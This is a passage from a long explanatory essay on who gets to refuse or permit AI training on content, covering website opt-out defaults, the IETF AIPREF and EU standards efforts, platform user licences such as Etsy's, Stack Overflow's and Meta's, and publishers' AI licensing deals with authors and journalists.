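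About 1% of the Czech shops permit all uses, and the remaining 39% or so have no Content Signals line. Their owners may have cleared the setting, or Shoptet may never have applied it to those shops, but the files don't show which.

A shop's owner does not hold the rights to everything on its pages. The manufacturer may have taken the product photographs, and customers write the reviews. When Shoptet preselects a refusal, it also refuses on behalf of the manufacturer and customers, who may never have heard of Shoptet.

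#### How far the figures reach

Lawenda formed his hypotheses after a first look at the data, so he presents the tests as exploratory. A more serious weakness is that his lists leave out many of the sites whose owners are most determined to refuse, because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt and rarely records a site that blocks its crawler.

He could measure this gap in Slovakia, where the domain registry publishes all its names. In a random sample of 10,000 names, 4.30% of the reachable sites refused training, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list. Defaults set only 30% of the refusals in the sample, while individual files accounted for 47%. The sample represents a whole country better than the list does, so the Czech figure of 78% is probably too high for the entire Czech web. It could also be too low, because Cloudflare can block AI crawlers inside its network without leaving any trace in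 a site's files.

Popular sites refuse crawlers 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites, depending on the country. The gap already existed in 2024, when Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited three collections of training data. They found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, against 3.4% of a random sample. Large sites are more likely to have staff who maintain these files, but they may also have more to lose.

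Lawenda did not ask any owners what they wanted, or whether they knew about the setting.

### What a default protects and what it decides

The low uptake of optional settings could mean that few owners mind AI training, that they don't know about the setting, or that they expect crawlers to ignore it. Shoptet's default protects an owner who would object but never gets round to it, whereas an optional setting almost certainly would not. A mistaken refusal is also easier to correct, because an owner who wants her shop in the training data can change the setting and wait for the next crawl. An owner who discovers too late that her platform left the site open can't easily get her pages out of a finished model.

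But Shoptet has decided for thousands of businesses that may have wanted something else. A small shop might be glad if chatbots knew its products. Lawenda points out that changing a single default can make thousands of shops visible or invisible to AI assistants, and that defaults affect how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text is available for training. Shoptet could reverse its default and open the same shops to training just as quickly. Platforms that write no signal also affect their customers, whose sites stay open unless the customers act.

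The protective argument supports having the default more than it supports treating it as the owner's decision. When thousands of shops share the same line, nobody can tell from it what any one owner thinks. Asking owners would help, and since July 2025 Cloudflare has asked customers who add a new domain whether to block AI crawlers. This at least records the domain owner's choice, though not the choices of the people whose work appears there.

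The legal effect of a default is uncertain. Article 4(3) requires rightholders to have "expressly" reserved the use, and a shopkeeper who has never opened the settings page may not have done so. If courts rejected default settings on this ground, most of the refusals on the Czech list would lose their legal force. If courts accepted them, a software company could reserve rights for people who don't know it has done so. The Hamburg appeal court let a photographer rely on his agency's ban, but he had chosen that agency to market his pictures.

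### The search for a common standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has had a working group on AI preferences, AIPREF, since January 2025. According to its charter, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, the group is to agree on a vocabulary for preferences, ways to attach them to content, and a method for reconciling conflicting preferences.

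The group meant to finish in August 2025, but in November its chairs reported that a final call for objections had failed. IETF slides from the meeting give August 2026 as the new target. According to Keller, who co-edits the vocabulary, publishers wanted a way to refuse AI summaries while staying in search results, but AI developers that also run search engines replied that search now depends too heavily on AI to separate the two. Keller says members also disagreed about whether to include a catch-all category for uses nobody has thought of yet.

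Only another draft had appeared by the end of August 2026. That month's version, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), had two categories, AI training and search, and included a warning that it did not reflect consensus. By the end of October the proposal also covered AI answers but was still a draft, according to *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (AI観測ラボ, 2026), a Japanese guide for website owners.

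AIPREF does not specify who is entitled to set a preference. Keller and Thomson define the "declaring party" as whoever expresses one, and they warn that a robots.txt file shows only that it came from a server. The preferences in it may be the server operator's own, someone else's or a mixture. If preferences conflict, the most restrictive one normally applies. For example, if an illustrator's image file permits training but the website that displays it refuses, the result is a refusal. The result is the same if she refuses and the website permits training. This rule favours contributors who object, if their signal survives, but it lets any host overrule a contributor who wants to take part. A contract that permits the use can take precedence over the signals.

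The charter also excludes registries of preferences from the group's work, so AIPREF will not build a database that could cover copies on other people's sites. The shared opt-out that the four AI companies support does not cover those copies either. Kelley's proposal lets a "service operator" set preferences for parts of a site, and OpenAI addresses its announcement to website operators.

#### The Commission's list

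The European Commission is trying to settle which formats AI developers must look for. In July 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice to help providers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 1.3 of its copyright chapter, companies that sign commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt. They also commit to respecting other suitable machine-readable protocols that come from a recognised standards body or have been generally agreed through an EU-level process.

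That agreement has proved difficult. The Commission consulted on possible protocols from December 2025 to January 2026 and examined seven. The Disruptive Competition Project reports that participants at a workshop on 2 June disagreed so widely that the Commission delayed the next one. It also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out. Lawenda found no published list by October, and on 19 October Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still named the lack of an agreed standard among the problems with opt-outs. CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* reports that the Commission intends to review the list at least every two years once it exists.

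The Commission assesses whether a protocol is state of the art, technically workable and widely adopted by rightholders. It does not require a protocol to show that the person using it is a rightholder, or has asked one. Its choice of formats will still affect who can object in practice. If the list adds only TDMRep to robots.txt, rightholders without a website will continue to depend on whoever runs the sites that carry their work. If it includes photo metadata, a photographer can at least embed her refusal in the picture file. Reservations in other appropriate formats remain legally effective under the code, but a developer's crawler may not check for them.

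The registry study covers entitlement in more detail, including procedures for disputes and redress. But the registry would not "adjudicate ownership" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*). An author and a publisher who both claimed a book would therefore have to settle the dispute elsewhere. Someone who appears in a photograph but owns no rights in it could not register a refusal.

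## Platform terms: when the service decides for its users

People who post on somebody else's platform can't edit its robots.txt file, and a developer that has licensed the posts from the platform can disregard that file and any other reservation of rights. The platform can grant this licence because each user first licensed the posts to it, usually by ticking a box when opening an account.

### A user licence, word by word

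Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, has a fairly typical licence. *Etsy Expands AI Training Rights Over Seller Content* (Morton, 2026) describes it as non-exclusive, worldwide, royalty-free, irrevocable, sublicensable and perpetual. Sellers still own their photographs, descriptions and videos, but Etsy may reproduce, modify and distribute them and create derivative works. Square, a payments company, lists nearly the same terms for its AI tools, right after stating that the user owns the content.

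The most important word for training is "reproduce", because collecting works and training on them both involve copying. "Modify" covers the cleaning and reformatting in between. A licence this broad may cover training without mentioning AI.

"Worldwide" matters because each country has its own copyright law. A licence limited to Canada would not cover copies on a server in Ireland, but a worldwide licence lets the platform train wherever it has computers.

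"Royalty-free" means the platform owes the user nothing, even if it charges others for the material. In February 2024, Reuters reported that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. Reddit's terms did not entitle the users who wrote those posts to any of the money.

Such a sale usually relies on the word "sublicensable" in the terms, which lets the platform pass its permission on to others. Without this right, a platform could train its own model on the posts but would need users' permission before letting another developer copy those posts. A platform that has the right can make a single deal with the developer without asking users again, and they may learn of it from the news.

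"Irrevocable" means that the user can't withdraw the permission, and "perpetual" means that it never expires. Morton points out that removing a listing or closing a shop may therefore not end Etsy's right to use what the seller has already uploaded. Not every platform goes this far. Under Facebook's long-standing terms, the licence ends once the company deletes the post from its systems.

The power to change the terms by notice usually appears in a separate clause. For example, under the terms for outside software developers in Etsy's *Our House Rules*, Etsy announces important changes by email or in the developer's account, and developers accept them by continuing to use the service after they take effect. Anyone who disagrees must stop using the service and close the account. A platform can use a clause like this to add AI to a licence that doesn't mention it.

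*Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a student note in the *Texas Law Review*, describes American law as favorable to this practice. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, could start training on American users' posts without giving them special notice. The note argues that people who joined a platform years before generative AI existed face an ultimatum, because they must either leave or grant the new permission for nothing extra in return.

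Closing an Etsy shop before new terms take effect may not help the seller much. She has agreed only to the old terms and can argue that they did not cover training. But the old licence was also perpetual, and Morton considers it broad enough that Etsy may already have been training on sellers' content.

#### What the owner can still do

A user who has granted such a licence still owns her copyright. She can sell the same drawing to a publisher, sue a stranger who prints it on mugs, and reserve her rights against developers that have no deal with the platform. She can't sue the platform, or a developer it has licensed, for uses the licence allows.

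*Training AI on User-Generated Content* illustrates this with an American lawsuit, *Andersen v. Stability AI*. Artists sued the developer of an image generator over pictures taken from the web, and a judge let their main copyright claim proceed. Stability had no licence from anyone, but the artists' argument would not work against a developer that got the same pictures from a platform entitled to license them.

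The platform's permission has limits. Users can't license what they don't own, so if somebody uploads a stranger's photograph, the platform gets no permission from the photographer. Some courts also read broad licences narrowly. German copyright law limits an unspecific grant of rights to what the contract's purpose requires, so a seller who let Etsy display her pictures in 2015 could argue that training was not part of that purpose. EU law also protects consumers against unfair terms. An American seller has fewer arguments and may have to make them alone. An earlier version of the user terms in Etsy's *Our House Rules* requires individual arbitration for disputes with users in North and South America and rules out class actions.

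### Stack Overflow and the answers its users tried to withdraw

On Stack Overflow, programmers answer one another's questions without pay. In May 2024, the company announced a deal that gave OpenAI access to its data. According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*, many contributors were angry that nobody had asked them, and one announced a plan to delete or deface their answers "one by one".

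TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal* reports that a game designer named Ben replaced his highest-rated answers with a protest message. Within an hour, moderators had restored the original text and suspended his account for seven days. Stack Overflow's terms state that users "cannot revoke permission" for the company to publish, store and use their posts, or to let others do so.

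According to an email that one user posted online, the reason for the restorations was that a question or answer, once posted, becomes "part of the collective efforts of others who have also contributed". ITPro could not confirm that the email came from Stack Overflow, but the argument fits the way the site works, since other users correct answers, comment on them and link to them. If an author replaces an answer with a slogan, people with broken programs lose a source of help, and the users who improved the answer lose their work. The site had treated defacement as vandalism long before its deal with OpenAI.

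This is a good reason to keep an answer on the site, but a much weaker reason to give it to OpenAI. Stack Overflow could have restored Ben's answers to the site, so that readers lost nothing, and still left them out of the data it supplied to OpenAI.

One reply to this is that when five people have edited an answer, it isn't obvious that its first author should be able to withhold all of it. That reply is weak for an answer that only Ben wrote. The other is that contributors also publish their posts under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse them if they credit the author and share adaptations under the same licence. OpenAI might have been free to use the posts without a deal, though lawyers disagree about whether a trained model can meet those conditions. Even so, the platform could have declined to help.

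Under Stack Overflow's standing rules, an author can normally delete an answer unless the person who asked the question has accepted it. ITPro describes a stricter rule, reporting that users can't delete posts at all. An author can also ask the site to remove their name from a post, which leaves the text in place. Neither option lets an author keep an answer online but out of the data that goes to AI developers.

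Stack Overflow is stricter with outsiders. It has published copies of its whole archive for years, but since the summer of 2024 anyone who downloads one has had to confirm that they won't use it to train a large language model. Contributors asked for the power to refuse such training, and the company uses that power for its own purposes.

### Meta's terms and other people's websites

Most platform licences cover what users upload. In October 2026, Meta proposed commercial terms that would also have covered its business customers' own websites. The terms would have let Meta "index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve, or crawl" web pages associated with a business account (Ortutay and Ciobanu, 2026, *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping*). Meta could then have used the content to "provide, develop, improve, research, train" its products (Cole, 2026, *Everyone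 Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*).

A newspaper with a Facebook page has a business account. In *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, Heer (2026) saw no way to refuse the terms except deleting the account. Suppose the newspaper's web editor blocks AI crawlers in robots.txt while a colleague in marketing keeps buying advertisements on Instagram. Buying the advertisements would commit the newspaper to terms that contradict the web editor's refusal. Its reporters and photographers would have no part in either decision, and a freelancer who had kept her copyright might have to argue that the newspaper had no right to license her pictures to Meta.

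Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported the terms on 15 October, two weeks before they were to take effect. The next day Meta deleted the word "train" and limited the uses to "advertising and business products". *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, 2026) notes that legal experts still thought the terms allowed broad scraping and might override robots.txt. Deleting "train" does little because the terms still include "develop" and "improve", and a company can develop an advertising product by training a model.

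Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the purpose was to collect accurate information about products for sale, "not about scraping news sites". But the original clause covered "any content". Meta may well have wanted only prices and product descriptions, but it could have limited the clause to those.

The opposition was unusually well organised. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents American publishers, called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal". On 28 October, the Oslo District Court suspended them in Norway until it could assess their legality. Ortutay and Ciobanu report that 180 media companies had asked for the suspension, while EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026) says ten brought the case. A Brazilian court also issued an injunction, and two US senators, one from each party, asked Meta to withdraw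 the terms. On 5 November, Meta took down the preview and postponed the change indefinitely, according to *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026).

On 30 October, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into whether Meta holds a dominant position and has abused it by imposing unfair terms on businesses that depend on its services (CMA, 2026). It has made no finding so far, and the first stage runs until January 2027.

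Publishers still face such terms despite the pause. Southern (2026), in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, points out that the advertising terms still in force let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, including for training. The British investigation also covers these terms, according to the CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (2026).

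Only businesses and their representatives won anything in this dispute. Competition law protects a publisher from unfair terms imposed by a dominant company, but it does not require the consent of the publisher's own writers. The dispute also changed nothing for ordinary Facebook and Instagram users. Meta can already train on their public posts, although Europeans can object by filling in a form.

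### Etsy sellers and Udemy teachers

Etsy's sellers had less success. On 26 October 2026, Etsy published terms that explicitly add AI training to the licence and are due to take effect on 16 December. They allow Etsy and its "third party partners and vendors" to use sellers' content to develop, train, test and improve AI systems. The Straits Times' *Many Etsy sellers close up shop over site’s new AI policy* (2026) reports that many longtime sellers said in November that they had left. One of them, the Canadian illustrator Aaron Millard, deleted a shop with more than 11,000 sales just before the holiday season.

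Etsy said it wanted to improve search, seller tools and fraud detection, and on 23 November it revised the terms. It now promises not to train models "designed to replace your creativity" or to make copycat versions of sellers' products. The text supports Morton's (2026) reading in *Etsy Revises AI Training Terms Following Seller Backlash* that Etsy binds itself but only describes its "purpose" in working with partners. If a partner's model imitated a seller's jewellery, she might therefore have no promise to enforce. Okeke, in *What Etsy sellers must know about new AI training rules*, reads the promise more broadly, as a commitment by both Etsy and its partners.

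The revision also removed any mention of opt-out rights. The October version had made the training permission subject to any such rights in Etsy's privacy policy. Morton found no way for American sellers to keep their content out of training while continuing to sell on the site, and Okeke, who compared the old and new terms, found no explicit opt-out either. European and British sellers may have some protection for their personal data, but photographs of products such as teapots usually don't contain any.

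Etsy forbids outsiders to train AI on anything they collect from the site without its permission, even if they copy it by hand. A seller may welcome this, since it could keep her designs away from imitators, and she can still give her own photographs to any developer she likes. But Etsy decides which developers get the marketplace's collection, and it can give them her pictures whether or not she agrees.

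In August 2024 Udemy, which sells online courses, included its teachers in a generative AI programme by default and gave them about three weeks to opt out. Teachers who missed the September deadline had to wait for the next annual window.

A company that trains its models once a year has some reason to set a deadline, because honouring a withdrawal in the middle of training can be expensive. But that doesn't explain why Udemy couldn't record refusals all year and apply them to the next round. A teacher who was on holiday for those three weeks couldn't keep her lectures out of anything Udemy trained before the next window.

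### Can a platform sue over posts it doesn't own?

Platforms that license their users' posts have an interest in stopping others from taking them for free. But non-exclusive licensees can't sue for copyright infringement, so platforms have tried contract law and claims about access to their servers.

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, sued Bright Data, a company that collects and sells public web data. X argued that Bright Data had broken X's terms of service, which prohibit scraping. In May 2024, Judge William Alsup, who later ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, dismissed the case, treating the two parts of X's complaint separately.

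Alsup held that the federal Copyright Act overrode X's state-law claims about copying and selling posts. Congress gave authors the right to control copying, with limits such as fair use. If X could forbid copying through its terms, it would in effect have a private copyright system over other people's works, without those limits. He also noted that X wanted an owner's power to exclude others while still benefiting from not owning the posts, because American law shields platforms from much of the liability for what users publish.

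The other part was about access to X's servers. These are X's own property, and copyright law does not stop X from protecting them. But X had not shown that the scraping impaired the servers, so this part failed too.

Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, and Reddit has tried different legal approaches in two lawsuits. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging breach of its user agreement, unjust enrichment and interference with its servers. In October 2025 it sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-collection firms in a federal court in New York, accusing them of getting around Google's technical protections to take Reddit posts from search results. Neither complaint depends on Reddit owning the posts. The contract claim against Anthropic is close to what Alsup rejected. His argument about state law doesn't apply to the New York case, which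 relies on a federal law against circumventing technical barriers.

Reddit also presents itself as its users' protector. Companies that pay for its data get a notice when someone deletes a post, so they can delete it too, while scrapers get no notice. This helps someone who regrets a post about a divorce, but not someone who wants to leave a post up and keep it out of training.

The outcome of these suits would matter less to users than to the companies. If Reddit wins, it can charge developers more, and users still can't refuse its deals. If it loses on Alsup's reasoning, developers without a deal can take public posts more freely, and users' only remedy is to sue for copyright infringement themselves, which few would do over a comment.

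### Who holds the setting on a work account

In May 2024, users of Slack, a workplace messaging service, noticed a page explaining that the company analysed customers' messages and files to develop machine learning models. Customers could opt out only by having a workspace owner email Slack, so an employee could not opt out herself, even if she had written thousands of messages there.

Slack replied that it used the models to recommend channels and emoji and to rank search results, and that it didn't train large language models on customers' data. It rewrote the page to make this clearer, which addressed the most alarming interpretation of the policy. Under the new wording, a workspace owner still has to send the email to opt out.

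The rule follows from Slack's contract with its customer, the organisation that pays for the workspace, which treats the messages as that customer's data. This often makes sense, as a company has trade secrets to protect and could hardly negotiate separately for each employee. But an employee who discusses her illness with a manager may mind very much if Slack learns from those messages, even if the company does not.

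AI companies similarly distinguish between consumers and businesses. In its March 2023 terms, OpenAI (2023) promised not to improve its services with material from its API, which businesses use to build its models into their own products. It could use material from its other services, including ChatGPT, unless the user opted out through a form. Companies were still making this distinction in August 2025, when Anthropic began asking individual users whether it could train on their conversations with Claude but left its business customers out of the change.

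An accountant who uses her own chatbot account to ask about a client's tax return can turn training off herself. If she uses her firm's account, the provider probably won't train on her messages by default, so she may be better protected without doing anything. But if the firm has agreed to share its data, she can't overrule it, and the provider's promise not to train on her messages doesn't stop the firm from using them to train its own model. The client can't change the training setting on either account.

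*How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that people should always be able to opt out of having an AI tool train on their use of it. On a work account, that would require a setting for each employee as well as one for the administrator, and someone would have to decide which setting applies when the two conflict.

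### Requiring opt-in through consumer law

*Training AI on User-Generated Content* proposes making platforms ask users first, rather than improving opt-outs. A sentence deep in the terms of service would no longer be enough. Every American state has a law against unfair and deceptive business practices, and some of these laws list particular practices. California's, for example, forbids advertising furniture without saying that the buyer will have to assemble it. The note would have legislatures add to these lists the use, acquisition or licensing of user-generated content for generative AI training without "users' specific informed consent".

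The note argues for state law partly because its author doesn't expect Congress to pass a general data protection law soon. State consumer laws also let both individuals and attorneys general sue. In Texas, the note's main example, consumers can waive their rights under the state's consumer statute only if they have a lawyer and roughly equal bargaining power, so a platform could not remove the new protection with a tick box. The Texas attorney general has used the statute, along with privacy law, to obtain a billion-dollar settlement from Meta over facial data.

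Individuals who sue in Texas must show a financial loss or mental anguish, which the note acknowledges as a difficulty. The market value of an ordinary Facebook post is "probably exactly zero dollars". The note therefore relies on people who earn money from their posts and on those who suffer serious harm, such as people whose photographs help a model produce sexual images of them. Most users would depend on the attorney general, who doesn't need to prove that each of them lost money.

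Companies might also obey only in the states that pass the law. The note expects that adoption by a few large states, perhaps California, Texas and Pennsylvania, would lead companies to comply nationwide, as they often do with the strictest state privacy rules. But it acknowledges that pornography sites responded to age-verification laws by withdrawing from the states that had them.

The Copyright Act may be a bigger obstacle than either. If X can't use state law to create a private right over the copying of public posts, a developer will argue that Texas can't create one for the people who wrote them. The note presents the proposal as a way to achieve copyright law's aims without its complications, which won't help in court. A state could answer that it is only regulating how companies obtain consent from consumers, as it does with many other contracts. That answer is fairly strong when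 a platform takes a licence from its users but weak when a developer with no contract scrapes a public page, and the proposed wording covers both.

A consent box could also leave users with the same ultimatum. Unless the law forbids platforms to make consent a condition of service, Etsy could ask every seller a separate question about AI training and close the shops of those who say no. Sellers would at least notice what they were agreeing to, and a platform that had to ask openly might offer better terms. The law would also protect only account holders. A person who models for a seller's photographs, or an employee whose firm signed the contract with Slack, would still not be asked for consent.

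## Publisher deals: what authors and journalists were asked

Unlike platforms, which get their licence when a user ticks a box, publishers rely on contracts that authors signed, often years before large language models existed. Several publishers have used such contracts to license books and journals to AI companies. Some did so without telling the authors, while others included only books whose authors had agreed.

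### What the contract lets a publisher sell

The Welch Medical Library at Johns Hopkins University warns researchers that a publisher that owns the copyright to a work may decide whether to license it for training and whether the author gets any royalties.

Publishers of novels and general nonfiction tend to acquire fewer rights. Their typical contracts cover publication as a book and in excerpts and leave all other rights with the author, according to *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*, a statement by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation. On that reading, these publishers have to ask the author before they include a book in an AI deal.

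Other contracts don't mention AI but give the publisher broad powers to license the work to others or make derivatives of it. Ben Denne, who runs academic book publishing at Cambridge University Press, says in Authors Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) that the derivatives clause in the press's contracts "technically does cover us". The Australian Society of Authors disagrees, arguing that publishers need explicit consent because training is a new use that nobody contemplated when signing.

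American courts have settled similar disputes over older technologies mainly by the wording of the contract. In 2001, a federal judge in New York refused to stop a company from selling e-books of novels that Random House had published, because Random House's contracts covered publication only "in book form". But in 1998, an appeals court held that Igor Stravinsky's 1939 licence for the use of his music in Disney's *Fantasia* extended to videocassettes. A publisher with a broad licensing clause therefore has a reasonable argument that the clause covers AI training, even if the author never imagined that use.

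Deals also give AI companies different rights. A training licence lets a company copy books to adjust a model's weights. A retrieval licence lets a finished model look up passages when a user asks a question, and display terms limit how much of the text the user sees. *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, a survey of news licensing by the American advocacy group Public Knowledge, notes that it isn't always clear which of these a deal covers.

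The difference between training and retrieval matters most when a licence ends. Denne expects most training agreements to run for two to five years. When one ends, the developer destroys the dataset but keeps the models it has already trained, and must renew the licence to train new ones. With retrieval, the publisher can cut off access.

### Taylor & Francis and Wiley: no choice

In May 2024, the British company Informa told investors that its academic publisher, Taylor & Francis, would give Microsoft access to its content. Microsoft would pay more than $10 million at first and further sums over the next three years, according to The Bookseller's *Academic authors shocked after Taylor & Francis sells access to their research*. Ruth Alison Clemens, an English literature lecturer whose work Taylor & Francis had published, heard about the deal by word of mouth two months later.

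Janet Salmons, who has three books with the Taylor & Francis imprint Routledge, wrote to ask what was happening. *Routledge Sells Out Authors to AI* (Salmons, 2024) quotes an editor's reply that the standard contracts "do not enable authors to opt out from a specific use". The editor added that such licensing helps authors' ideas make the fullest possible contribution. Salmons answered that her books set out a system for classifying forms of collaboration, which makes sense only as a whole. Another editor later told her that her work had already gone to two AI companies and that she could not withdraw it.

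After a second AI agreement, Informa (2024) expected more than $75 million in AI-related revenue for the year. Informa (2025) reported that Taylor & Francis grew by 11.9% in the first half of 2025, but by only 3% to 4% without its one-off data licences. Taylor & Francis signed no new one-off contracts in the first half of 2026, although Informa is exploring further licences with AI companies and other businesses (Informa, 2026). Taylor & Francis says authors are entitled to royalties under their existing contracts, but academics told The Bookseller that they were getting nothing extra.

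Wiley, an American academic publisher, increased its AI licensing revenue from $23 million in the 2024 financial year to $40 million in 2025, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Reports Big Jump in Profits in Fiscal 2025*. Its AI-related revenue reached $49 million in 2026, as reported in Research Information's *Wiley research business grows as publisher hails ‘breakout year’*. In 2024 Wiley confirmed that authors could not opt out and would receive whatever their contracts provided, according to The Bookseller's *Wiley set to earn $44m from AI rights deals, confirms no opt-out*.

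Josh Jarrett, who leads Wiley's AI business, defends this in The Bookseller's *Wiley launches AI tool for authors as new partnership is announced*. He says that author contracts generally cover different forms of licensing, that Wiley pays the royalties they require, and that publishers have to keep pace with fast-moving technology companies. Neither publisher asked its authors, so there is no rate of agreement to report for either.

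### Johns Hopkins: silence means yes

In July 2025, Johns Hopkins University Press told its authors that it would license their books for training unless they opted out by the end of August. The Baltimore Banner reported that the press expected authors to earn less than $100 per title for each licence. At that rate, a licence covering all of the press's roughly 3,000 older titles would earn the authors less than $300,000 in total.

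Barbara Kline Pope, the press's director, gave several reasons for the deal. She suspected that AI companies already had the books from pirate sites, and thought a contract was the best way to control how the companies used them. The terms would stop the licensee from generating competing content. She also feared that the chance to make such deals would soon pass, and the press wanted the income.

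Authors who refused had to sign an addendum acknowledging that their work "may suffer" because the press would not use its AI rights. The press may have included this clause only to protect itself from complaints about lost sales or visibility, but it made refusing more worrying than doing nothing, which required no signature. The press does not appear to have published how many authors refused or what became of the scheme.

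### Cambridge and HarperCollins: silence means no

Cambridge University Press began asking its book authors for permission in spring 2024, in an email that Leiter (2024) reprinted on his philosophy blog. In Cambridge University Press's *Uncharted territory*, Denne concedes that AI licensing could count as another form of sublicensing, but he thinks the new content these systems generate makes it different enough to ask authors first.

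Cambridge had approached about 17,000 authors by January 2025 and later more than 40,000. In *Generative AI*, Cambridge University Press & Assessment reports that a majority opted in and that it signed a "significant revenue-generating deal" for part of its list. Cambridge's managing director, Mandy Hill, said that only a small minority declined, according to UKSG's *CUP asks authors for AI permission*. None of these statements gives a percentage, and all of them would be true if 55% had agreed, 5% had refused and 40% had never replied.

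Authors receive 20% of the net revenue for their title. If a deal brings in $5 million, split equally among 10,000 books, each book earns $500 and its author gets $100. With only 1,000 books, each author gets $1,000. For retrieval, Denne expects to divide the money according to how often a tool uses each book.

The scheme is only partly opt-in. An existing book is included only if all its authors agree, and Denne says that a "sizable number" of titles are stuck because only some of their authors have agreed. For a collection of chapters by different people, however, Cambridge asks only the editors and treats their answer as covering everyone, so the other contributors have no say. Denne explains that contributors typically get no royalties and that contacting them all would be impossible. New contracts are opt-out, with an AI clause that Cambridge removes if the author asks.

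HarperCollins, one of the largest trade publishers, made a simpler offer in November 2024. Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024) describes a three-year licence for selected older nonfiction, at $5,000 a book. Authors who opted in would get half, $2,500, which HarperCollins would not deduct from their royalties. The publisher didn't name the AI company, but a source told Bloomberg that it was Microsoft.

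The Authors Guild praised HarperCollins for asking authors but thought half was far too much for the publisher to keep. The Guild would give the publisher about what an agent charges, plus the cost of any extra work, such as preparing the files. At a typical agent's fee of 15%, an author would get up to $4,250. The deal also stops the AI system from reproducing more than 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book. Friedman's *Bloomsbury notifies authors about AI licensing deal* reports that Bloomsbury has since made its authors an opt-in offer too, at a 20% royalty.

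| Publisher | What the author could do | What a participating author gets | If the author never replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor & Francis, Wiley | Nothing | Royalties under the existing contract | The book is in |
| Johns Hopkins | Refuse by the end of August 2025 | Under $100 per title and licence | The book is in |
| Cambridge, existing books | Agree, now or later | 20% of the title's net revenue | The book is out |
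| HarperCollins | Agree | $2,500 for three years | The book is out |

### AudioSparx and the members who did not answer

AudioSparx, a library that licenses music for films and advertisements, let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI. About 10% did, according to Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who once led Stability's audio team and now campaigns against opt-outs. In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, he argues that few people opt out because most don't know that they can, or don't know how.

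He bases this on opinion polls in which 93% of musicians in Australia and New Zealand, and 94% of visual artists in Britain, said that AI companies should pay rightholders for training. He reasons that with so many creators objecting to unpaid training, far more than 10% would opt out if they understood the choice. He also points to the Udemy teachers who were angry to find that they had missed their deadline.

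But the polls were about payment, and AudioSparx was offering a licensing deal. A musician can insist that developers pay and still be content with a licence her library has negotiated. AudioSparx members had also chosen to let strangers use their work as background music, so they may mind training less than most musicians.

Academic authors' responses partly support this rival reading. In a university press's survey of its authors, many called unlicensed training exploitative, but a clear majority supported well-planned partnerships, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2025). When Cambridge's press asked its authors, most agreed. Neither result transfers easily to musicians, who more often live off their work and may have to compete with a music generator.

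As with unused website settings, silence can have several explanations, so the 10% is only a minimum for the share of members who objected. Some of the others may have known and objected but found the procedure too much trouble.

AudioSparx could narrow this down by checking how many members opened the notice, then asking a random sample of those who did nothing whether they had understood it and what they wanted. Better still, a library could run an experiment in which one random group gets an opt-out, another gets an opt-in, and a third must answer yes or no before its next royalty payment. If 12% of the third group refused, Newton-Rex would be wrong about that library, but if 60% refused, he would be largely right, and the library would have been licensing music against the wishes of about half its members.

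### Newsrooms

News organisations have signed more of these deals than anyone else. Public Knowledge counts more than 100 signed by early 2025, covering over 700 news brands. The largest it mentions is OpenAI's five-year, $250 million agreement with News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*.

An opt-in like Cambridge's would give most staff reporters little control, because their employer usually owns what they write. A reporter can't withhold an article from the News Corp deal, but she can bargain, usually through a union, over how her employer uses AI and who gets the money.

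Politico's journalists obtained a right to notice through their union contract, which required 60 days' warning and negotiations before management introduced AI that would significantly affect their work. In late 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract in its use of automated summaries of live political events and a tool that wrote reports for subscribers. The ruling concerned Politico's own products, so it doesn't give reporters a say over a licence to an outside developer. A union would have to negotiate for that separately.

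French law entitles journalists to part of what publishers earn from the press publishers' right. Le Monde has said that it gives its journalists a quarter of this income, including income from its deal with OpenAI. The journalists still can't refuse the deal. By contrast, the AI search company Perplexity promises participating publishers 80% of a pool of subscription revenue, and each publisher decides whether its reporters receive any of it, subject to any union contract or local law.

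Freelancers who have kept their copyright are in a different position. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that newspapers and magazines had infringed freelancers' copyright by licensing their articles to electronic databases without permission. But publishers had already begun to demand electronic rights in new contracts, so the ruling did little for freelancers who wrote for them later. A freelancer who wants to keep AI rights today faces the same problem, because an editor can commission somebody else.

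### Translators

Even a publisher that wanted to ask everybody would struggle to find the translators. Agencies store commercial translations in a translation memory, a database that pairs each original sentence with its translation. If a new manual contains "Close the valve before cleaning" and the database already has "Close the valve before servicing", the software suggests the old translation. The agency then pays the translator less for that sentence.

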